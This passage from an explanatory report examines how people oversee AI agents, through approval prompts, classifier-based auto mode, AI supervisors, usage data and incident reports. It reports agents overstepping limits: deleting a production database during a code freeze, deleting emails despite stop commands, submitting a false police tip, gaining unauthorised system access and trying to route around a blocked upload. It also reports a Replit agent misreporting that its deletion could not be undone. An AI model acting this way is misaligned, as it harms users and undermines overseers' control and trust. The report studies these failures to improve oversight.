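| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

An early question might therefore suit a collaborative user better than a hands-off one, who might approve whatever the assistant proposed. The groups are only a rough guide, though, because they are based on 20 participants.

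The researchers then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. The trained models' predictions were 61 to 63 percent more accurate than those of the untrained models. In a separate trial, people rated an agent that used the predictions 37 percent more useful than the ordinary one. These results are promising, but two features of the scoring favour models that stay silent.

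People stepped in at about one step in eight, so a model that never predicts an intervention is right at 87.5 percent of steps. Guo and colleagues therefore also use a Perfect Timing Score, which rewards a prediction at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false alarms:

σ(*I* − 0.2 Σ*d*²)/σ(1)

Here *I* is 1 if the model predicts the right step and 0 otherwise, *d* is how many steps too early each false alarm comes, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that never predicts anything scores 0.68. A model that predicts the right step but also raises one false alarm three steps earlier scores only 0.42, although most people would prefer it to the model that never predicts anything if the intervention would have stopped a payment.

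The data also record when people stepped in, which is not always when they should have. If nobody noticed an error, the model learns to carry on in similar situations. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of the training and test data, which avoids the most obvious cases of missed errors, but the other participants will have missed some too. Such a model can reduce unnecessary questions, but it can't replace a check on whether the action is right.

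### AI models that supervise other agents

A second AI model can provide such a check. It doesn't get bored, and it can examine every consequential action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as supervisors in October 2026. They supervised agents that had to pay refunds, recall products and correct the inventory in the simulated back office of an online shop. The difficulty came from details such as an outdated refund policy or two customers with the same name.

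The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it ran, along with the agent's work so far. These actions included refunds, cancellations, emails and the final report that the task was complete. The supervisor could replace at most one action per run and had to let the others proceed. It didn't know whether the run would succeed. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

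Canale and Soulis measured the effect of an intervention by restoring the simulation to the moment before it. They then ran the agent five times from the supervisor's action and five times from the agent's original action, and compared the success rates. This excludes cases in which the agent would have recovered by itself.

| Supervisor | Change in success on failing runs | Interventions in 25 good runs | Average effect on good runs |
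|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 2 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 points | 3 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 points | 1 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 points | 8 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 points | 3 | 0.0 points |

The supervisors rescued a substantial share of the failing runs. They also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, but this did not lower the average success rate. The good runs already succeeded at least 80 percent of the time without help, so there was little room for improvement in one run to hide damage to another in the average. Most of the needless interventions replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent still completed its task.

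False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where far fewer runs fail. GPT-6 Luna intervened in all 62 failing runs and in 32 percent of the good ones. If only one run in 20 were failing, it would intervene in 35 percent of all runs, and six out of seven interventions would be unnecessary. If each intervention also required a person's attention, the supervisor would cause the approval fatigue it was meant to prevent.

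Models that could explain failures well were not always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it corrected a run after seeing all of it and knowing that it had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. In 40 percent of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive. It often used its one intervention to make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the original mistake. Like the models in PITCH, it tended to act too soon when it couldn't see what came next.

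The simulation also paused during each supervisor check. The two best supervisors generated an average of 5,906 and 8,660 tokens per check, which would take about 30 and 43 seconds at an assumed 200 tokens a second. GPT-6.1 Sol would need 5 seconds, but it prevented the fewest failures. A delay of half a minute is acceptable for a refund that a background agent processes overnight. In a live conversation, the assistant would have to hold each consequential action for that long or rely on a faster and probably weaker check.

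The supervisors could also compare each action with a written task and the shop's policies. A live assistant instead gets its instructions from speech, and if it mishears them, a supervisor that reads its transcript will make the same mistake.

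## Product rules, usage records and interviews

Unlike simulated users, customers can lose money and get tired of answering questions. Companies that sell AI agents have had to decide which actions need a customer's permission, and some have published records of how customers respond when asked.

### What the products may do unasked

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released assistants that start work without a request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app that keeps track of a person's connected apps, sends them a brief each morning and messages them when something needs their attention. It opened on 21 October to a waiting list of US subscribers. Duet checks with the person before it acts on their behalf. A classifier, here an AI model that allows or blocks actions, also has to approve Duet's actions.

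Anthropic says it built Duet to decide "when to check with you first". The model whose actions need checking therefore partly decides when to check with the user. If the model is overconfident, the classifier compensates only if it catches what the model missed.

OpenAI separates reading from acting in its dots, which *Introducing dots* presented in September as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports from OpenAI's help pages that this research is read-only. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) retells OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot detected the missing invoice, prepared it and sent it after the tester approved.

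Software can enforce a read-only limit by giving the dot no tools that change anything, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The rule for other work is less precise. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) says that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. However, an action can be more sensitive than it looks, like creating a calendar entry that automatically invites guests. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what their dots may do alone, and it lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Two people with the same product may therefore have very different amounts of control.

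More now depends on these approvals. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced a wider release on 2 December and gave the example of a dot that notices a television's price has dropped and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, and that Plus subscribers in the US can complete purchases in ChatGPT by approving them.

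Duet and dots mostly work in the background, where a question can wait. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep and wakes when an event arrives, such as a scheduled task. Claude Meetings, which Anthropic introduced on 12 November, has less time to wait because people add Claude to a video call and it starts the work while they talk. As in the Jarvis experiment, people in a meeting may take a while to respond to an assistant, and they often change their minds. An assistant that starts by drafting rather than sending gives them time to do both.

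Microsoft has proposed rules for how models themselves should defer to people. Under its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The requirement to fail covers cases that a stop button misses, because an agent can get around an obstacle and do damage before anyone thinks to stop it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September, so the draft doesn't describe how any current model behaves. Similarly, the product pages contain the companies' promises but don't report how often the products keep them.

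### Approval fatigue

The best records of people answering an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each request interrupts the person's work, a quick "yes" lets the work continue, and reading the request carefully almost always leads to the same answer. Users approved 93 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports a figure of 97 percent.

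A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because nearly all the requests may have been good. If 3 percent of requests are bad, someone who judges every request correctly approves 97 percent, and so does someone who rejects 3 percent at random.

OpenAI's experience suggests that most requests are acceptable. Its coding agent, Codex, can send requests for approval to a second AI agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it sees, even though it doesn't get tired. It may miss some bad requests, but a careful human would probably also approve most requests.

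Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they don't approve everything out of habit. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because users can disagree with a plan's approach and may reject it to ask for changes.

A controlled study by Anthropic gives much stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

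The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But unless the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous command, some of the decline could reflect differences between people, because those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Even the early figure is low. In the last Magentic-UI study, people caught about half of the errors, but they knew to look for them.

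Both readings of the approval rate can therefore be true. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and people catch 13.6 percent of those 100. They reject 14 dangerous requests and approve 86. If they approve 97 percent of all requests, they also reject 286 harmless ones, perhaps because they would have done the task differently. Most of their approvals are then correct, even though they approve most of the dangerous requests.

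Under the threshold rule, if people approve 86 percent of the unwanted emails in the ordinary case, asking is better than staying silent only when the probability is above 0.83, and better than acting only when it is below 0.54. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never the best option. People would have to catch at least 31 percent of unwanted emails for any question to be worth asking.

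Real users may do better than the testers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a person can judge "Send Dana the draft?" more easily than a command in an unfamiliar project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it presents fewer interruptions as a benefit of its product. But users would have to do much better than the testers for frequent questions to be a strong safeguard.

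Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. By June 2026, 43 percent of active command-line users had created rules that let Claude run any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same reaction among Codex users, who became frustrated and switched to an unrestricted mode.

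### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the person as the approver. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Duet uses the same classifier. As Anthropic describes it, a proposed action goes through these steps:

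1. If the action only reads information or edits a file inside the project folder, it goes ahead without a check by the classifier.
2. Otherwise, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
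5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to turn to the person.

The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of those cases. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer needless blocks. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

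In one incident that Anthropic describes, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. An approver that checks each action can catch this kind of workaround even if the user has stopped watching.

The classifier's success rate varies greatly with the test. Besides Anthropic's own tests, a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Outside researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested the classifier on 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage an action could do. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the results.

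| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 93% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 89% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| 142 dangerous actions in the outside test | 19% |

In the outside test, auto mode also blocked 20 percent of the harmless actions. The tests used different versions and defined danger differently, and another AI model did much of the grading in the outside test. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, so the classifier may never have checked some dangerous actions.

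The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the classifier detects danger better than it detects the limits of the user's permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

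An everyday assistant would often make this kind of mistake. The classifier has an advantage over the content checks in GPT-Live because it compares the action with the person's words. It could detect that an assistant is about to send Dana the draft when the person asked for the summary, but only if the word "no" reached the transcript.

In the study with paid testers, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, as can happen with a veto window and an undo button.

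Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which the stakes were higher. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The comparison also leaves out every session the safety system failed to flag.

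Automatic review can greatly reduce how often users are asked for approval. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a restricted area and need no approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer way in 4 of the rejected cases and asks the user in the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

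Someone who gets 3 requests instead of 720 has more reason to read each one, but also has less contact with the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. By the time a request arrives, the person may no longer know enough about the task to judge it, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Neither company has shown how well people answer these rarer requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

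### From approving to interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. The data cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
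|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn here runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step but keep monitoring the work. If so, automatic approval doesn't mean that people have given up control.

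The records are consistent with this interpretation but don't establish it. The data cover at most five months, so someone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have started about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the beginning.

Experienced users may also interrupt more turns because their turns contain more actions. A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that one prompt from a novice sets off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. That study rated people's expertise at the task instead of counting their sessions, so the groups don't match exactly. But if turns in the earlier data grew by a similar amount with experience, experienced users would have supervised slightly less closely per action, interrupting about once in 130 actions compared with once in 100 for new users.

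The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. A correction may prevent damage, but many interruptions have nothing to do with a wrong action. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they already had enough help (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent).

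Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, the most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to get approval. These stops mean the person doesn't have to notice every ambiguity. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and Gulati and colleagues found in experiments that models often ask too late for the answer to help.

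Anthropic's wider data also shows less human involvement in harder tasks. Across its public API, the service through which other companies use Claude, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they did not. One explanation is that people can't approve each step when a task has many steps, and this also applies to live assistants.

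All of this describes people who started when manual approval was the default. New users start in auto mode and see few of the individual actions. Those earlier users may have learned which commands to worry about by approving hundreds of them. If so, new users may not develop the same instinct for when to interrupt.

### Plans before and review after

Counts of approvals and interruptions leave out much of what people do to keep control. In June 2026, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

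- **Control beforehand.** They configure what the agent may do before they give it a task.
- **Planning together.** They work out an approach with the agent before it starts.
- **Live monitoring.** They watch the agent and respond while it works.
- **Later review.** They check the result after the agent has finished.

Only live monitoring requires a person to keep up with the agent. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes on the plan and then stops watching. Usage records would show someone who approves automatically and never interrupts, even though that developer shaped the work more than someone who clicks "yes" fifty times.

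The same pattern appears in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division of work is efficient, but it leaves people exposed to execution errors, the kind that pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator missed most often.

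Reviewers have to catch those errors later, which is demanding. Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers find agents' code difficult to review and use shortcuts, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. A test can only find the errors it checks for. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

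The interviews show how people supervise and why, but not how often each practice works. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all came from well-resourced organisations. The researchers chose experienced users because they expected less experienced ones to have more trouble with the same problems.

Knowing the subject seems to help people recover from an agent's mistakes. In sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 15 percent of those with expert users and 4 percent of those with novices. Novices abandoned 19 percent of such sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Part of this difference may come from the method, since Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected it. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who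 had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew which rules a program had to follow. This is good news for personal assistants, because most people know what they want to say in their own messages.

Less evidence exists on how people respond to unrequested help from an assistant in their daily work. The field study *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* supports the laboratory findings on breakpoints, but a programmer's dismissal of a suggestion doesn't show whether the suggestion was wrong or only badly timed.

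### Errors that leave no record

Real use has stakes and habits that experiments can't reproduce, but its records depend on somebody noticing a problem. Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. CowCorpus also leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

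Most of the evidence also comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API. Programmers can run tests, compare versions and review a change before they release it, and they can usually restore an earlier version days after a mistake. Auto mode relies on this when it lets Claude edit project files without a check. An assistant that handles email can't take back a message it has sent, so approving everything and reviewing the result later, which is reasonable in programming, could do much more damage with email.

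In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An assistant that asked for approval only before such actions would ask about once every 125 actions, which might be rare enough for people to read each request. Somebody would still have to notice mistakes in the other actions before they could be undone. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and a personal assistant that sends messages all day would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

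Companies could estimate how many mistakes go unnoticed by having reviewers check a random sample of actions that nobody rejected, interrupted or undid. Reviewers could run more tests on code. With a personal assistant, the user may be the only person who knows who should have received a summary, so the company would have to show users a few of the previous week's actions and ask whether they had wanted them.

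## Incident reports: when stopping or undoing failed

Incident reports work backwards from an error that somebody noticed. They can describe what people saw, believed and tried while the damage was growing, which usage records mostly leave out. The cases below are sorted by the part of effective control that failed most clearly, though in most cases more than one part failed.

None of these incidents involved an assistant in a spoken conversation. The AI agents worked from written instructions, and the oldest case concerns trading software from 2012. That software is still a useful comparison because it acted far faster than anyone could review its actions.

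### Noticing: a false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the following timeline.

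- **18 July, 11:27 p.m.** The model submitted a tip about a killing. It claimed to recall somebody "matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of a suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.
- **28 September.** Anthropic discovered the submission, 72 days later.
- **7 or 8 October.** Anthropic told the police. Press reports give the earlier date and Anthropic's own note the later one.
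- **9 October.** Anthropic published its findings and said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The error therefore did little harm, but not because of Anthropic's oversight. If the tip had reached a detective, a retraction in October could not have recovered the time spent on it.

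Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and it makes the case more relevant to everyday assistants, which also fill in forms without bad intent. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an omission from it would have left a task unfinished instead of allowing a false statement to the police.

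Another of Anthropic's errors went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had a record of this incident for about seven months, but the record couldn't help anyone notice the error until a person or a program read it.

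### Judging: Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Senior staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, but couldn't tell what. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the event in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. All eight still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares already traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, and on the server the technician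 missed, the signal still switched it on.

| 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began to email staff about an error it called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 such messages before the market opened. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Senior staff saw a large volume of unexplained holdings building up in one account. |
| The next 45 minutes | The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started there too. |
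| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. |

By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. If someone had needed three seconds to react, about 4,400 trades would have gone through in that time.

The emails had given Knight an hour and a half of warning. They named the fault and arrived about once a minute, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by monitoring these messages. If an assistant writes every problem into a log, its user will probably miss warnings in much the same way.

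Once trading began, staff had a sign of the error but too little information to judge it. The account held several kinds of trades, so they couldn't quickly see where the new ones came from. Their monitoring program didn't show the account's limit, and its reports were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

Knight made the problem worse by removing the newest code, because the older code was the dangerous part. Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the first day Knight used it. A person who tells an assistant to "go back to how it was" likewise assumes that the earlier version was safe.

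Staff could instead have disconnected the router and looked for the cause afterwards, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Disconnecting it would also have blocked legitimate orders, and the router handled about 1 percent or more of all trading in listed US shares.

A limit enforced by software would have helped more than a faster decision. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already used them for some strategies.

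Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions. Closing them was a compensating action, done at whatever prices the market offered. Other investors had no such remedy, though some had traded at worse prices because of Knight's orders. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that the firm's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days and that rivals had to help rescue it.

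### Intervening: an inbox and a phone

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could see what her OpenClaw agent was doing wrong but couldn't stop it from where she was. The agent ran on her Mac mini and had access to her email.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reports. Yue then connected her larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. It carried on despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote on 23 February. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the program there.

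TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, while the database describes an attempt to delete them. How much Yue could recover would depend on how they were deleted, since many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for some time.

Yue attributed the error to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the program replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. Here the instruction to wait was lost. The weeks of success on the test inbox were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a small inbox may never fill the model's context. Yue had also tried to make the agent cautious beforehand by deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, she said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

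Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not fully why it continued, since the commands to stop were new. Perhaps the program didn't pass them to the model until the current batch of work was finished. Either way, Yue's messages were only text for the model to process. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the model.

The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise offers little protection, because another compaction could remove it as easily as the earlier one removed the instruction.

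Simple software limits would have been more reliable. If Yue had been able to let the agent read email but not delete it, it could still have made its suggestions. A cap of ten deletions per approval would have paused the agent before the eleventh, even if Yue was away from her computer. She also needed a stop control on her phone that acted directly on the program. Users of spoken assistants need one too, because a background job may continue after the call in which they requested it.

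### Restoring: the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was partway through a 12-day experiment with Replit's AI programming agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted his production database, which held the live data. The agent told him that the deletion could not be undone, although he could have undone it straight away.

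Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the agent had told him Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway and reported that it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He said users could restore a backup with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

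Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, the design was weak because he got his information about how to repair the damage from the agent that had caused it. People may trust such an answer because the agent seems to be the best source on its own actions. A list of restorable versions from the backup software itself would have been better evidence.

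False information about undo can be added to the earlier calculation of how much undo protects people. Let *r* be the probability that somebody who notices a mistake goes on to undo it, instead of giving up because they think it is impossible. The average loss from an unwanted action becomes

*drc* + (1 − *dr*)*L*

where *d* is still the probability of noticing in time, *c* the cost of the undo and *L* the full loss. In the calendar example, people who noticed 75 percent of wrong entries lost an average of 4.75 minutes for each wrong entry, and the assistant could act from a probability of 0.54. If half of those people gave up, the average loss would rise to 10.4 minutes and the threshold to 0.72. Unnoticed errors account for 3.75 minutes of that loss, and giving up adds another 5.6. An assistant's mistaken claim about what it can reverse would then do more damage than people's failure to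 notice errors in the first place.

Delaying a rollback can also increase the amount of work it erases. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback function reverses "any database changes" along with the user's own edits and the record of the conversation with the AI. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a day rebuilding his data, a rollback the next morning would have removed that day's work as well.

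Replit responded with changes that rely less on anyone's judgement to prevent or undo mistakes. It began to separate the development database from the live one, improved its rollback systems and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these measures because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it ignores a code freeze.

### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

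A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Yue's experience, for example, shows that an agent will not always obey a typed "stop". The cases also reveal causes that a designer might not have thought to test, such as a lost instruction or an outdated function on one server. We can't tell from these cases how often such failures happen, because we would also need to know how many times nothing went wrong.

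Anthropic's search for unauthorised access is a rare case in which that number exists, but it is hard to use. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, a rate of one in 120 million transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered only transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the rate there was one in 47,000. That is about 2,600 times as high, although the two searches found almost the same incidents. Neither rate measures the risk to an ordinary user, because all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests without the safeguards of the released models.

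A search for unauthorised access could also easily miss an incident like the false tip, which was sent through a public form and so didn't require such access. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the tip.

Public reports are a much more selective sample than Anthropic's transcripts. An error is reported publicly only if somebody notices it, considers it serious enough to mention and is willing to make it public. An error that a person undoes within a minute usually seems too minor to mention. It leaves no victim or lasting damage, gives the person no reason to contact the company, and may take longer to describe than it took to fix.

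Incident reports can make undo look much less reliable than it is when people report permanent losses more often than losses they reversed. Suppose agents wrongly delete something 1,000 times. In 950 cases the person restores it at once, and one in 1,000 of these people reports the incident. In the other 50 cases the loss is permanent, and one in five people reports it. The public would see about 11 reports, and 10 of them would describe a permanent loss, even though undo worked 95 percent of the time.

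Lemkin's case became public even though he got his data back, probably because he posted about the deletion before posting that the rollback had worked. Yue's case attracted attention partly because her job was to make AI systems safe. Newspapers might not have reported it if someone with a less surprising job had lost the same emails. The AI Incident Database still didn't create its record of her case until 18 June, almost four months after the event.

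Companies have their own reasons not to disclose incidents. During a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model gained access to the websites of three real companies by guessing. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said that the model had stopped each time. The company responsible may see little reason to announce an error that ends quickly, but reports of such errors would help anyone trying to learn how often agents stop by themselves.

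The reports also differ in reliability. As a regulator, the SEC could examine Knight's internal systems and procedures, although the firm settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The accounts of OpenClaw and Replit each rest largely on one user's posts. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is Anthropic's report on its own models, and it omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Readers know which website received the false tip because the police named it.

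Even an accurate incident report can lead to too narrow a repair. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data after the market opened. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for only preventing the exact same problem from recurring. The tools that Anthropic built after its 2026 incidents may also be too narrow. They blocked every case the company had described, but Anthropic knew those cases when it built the tools, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.
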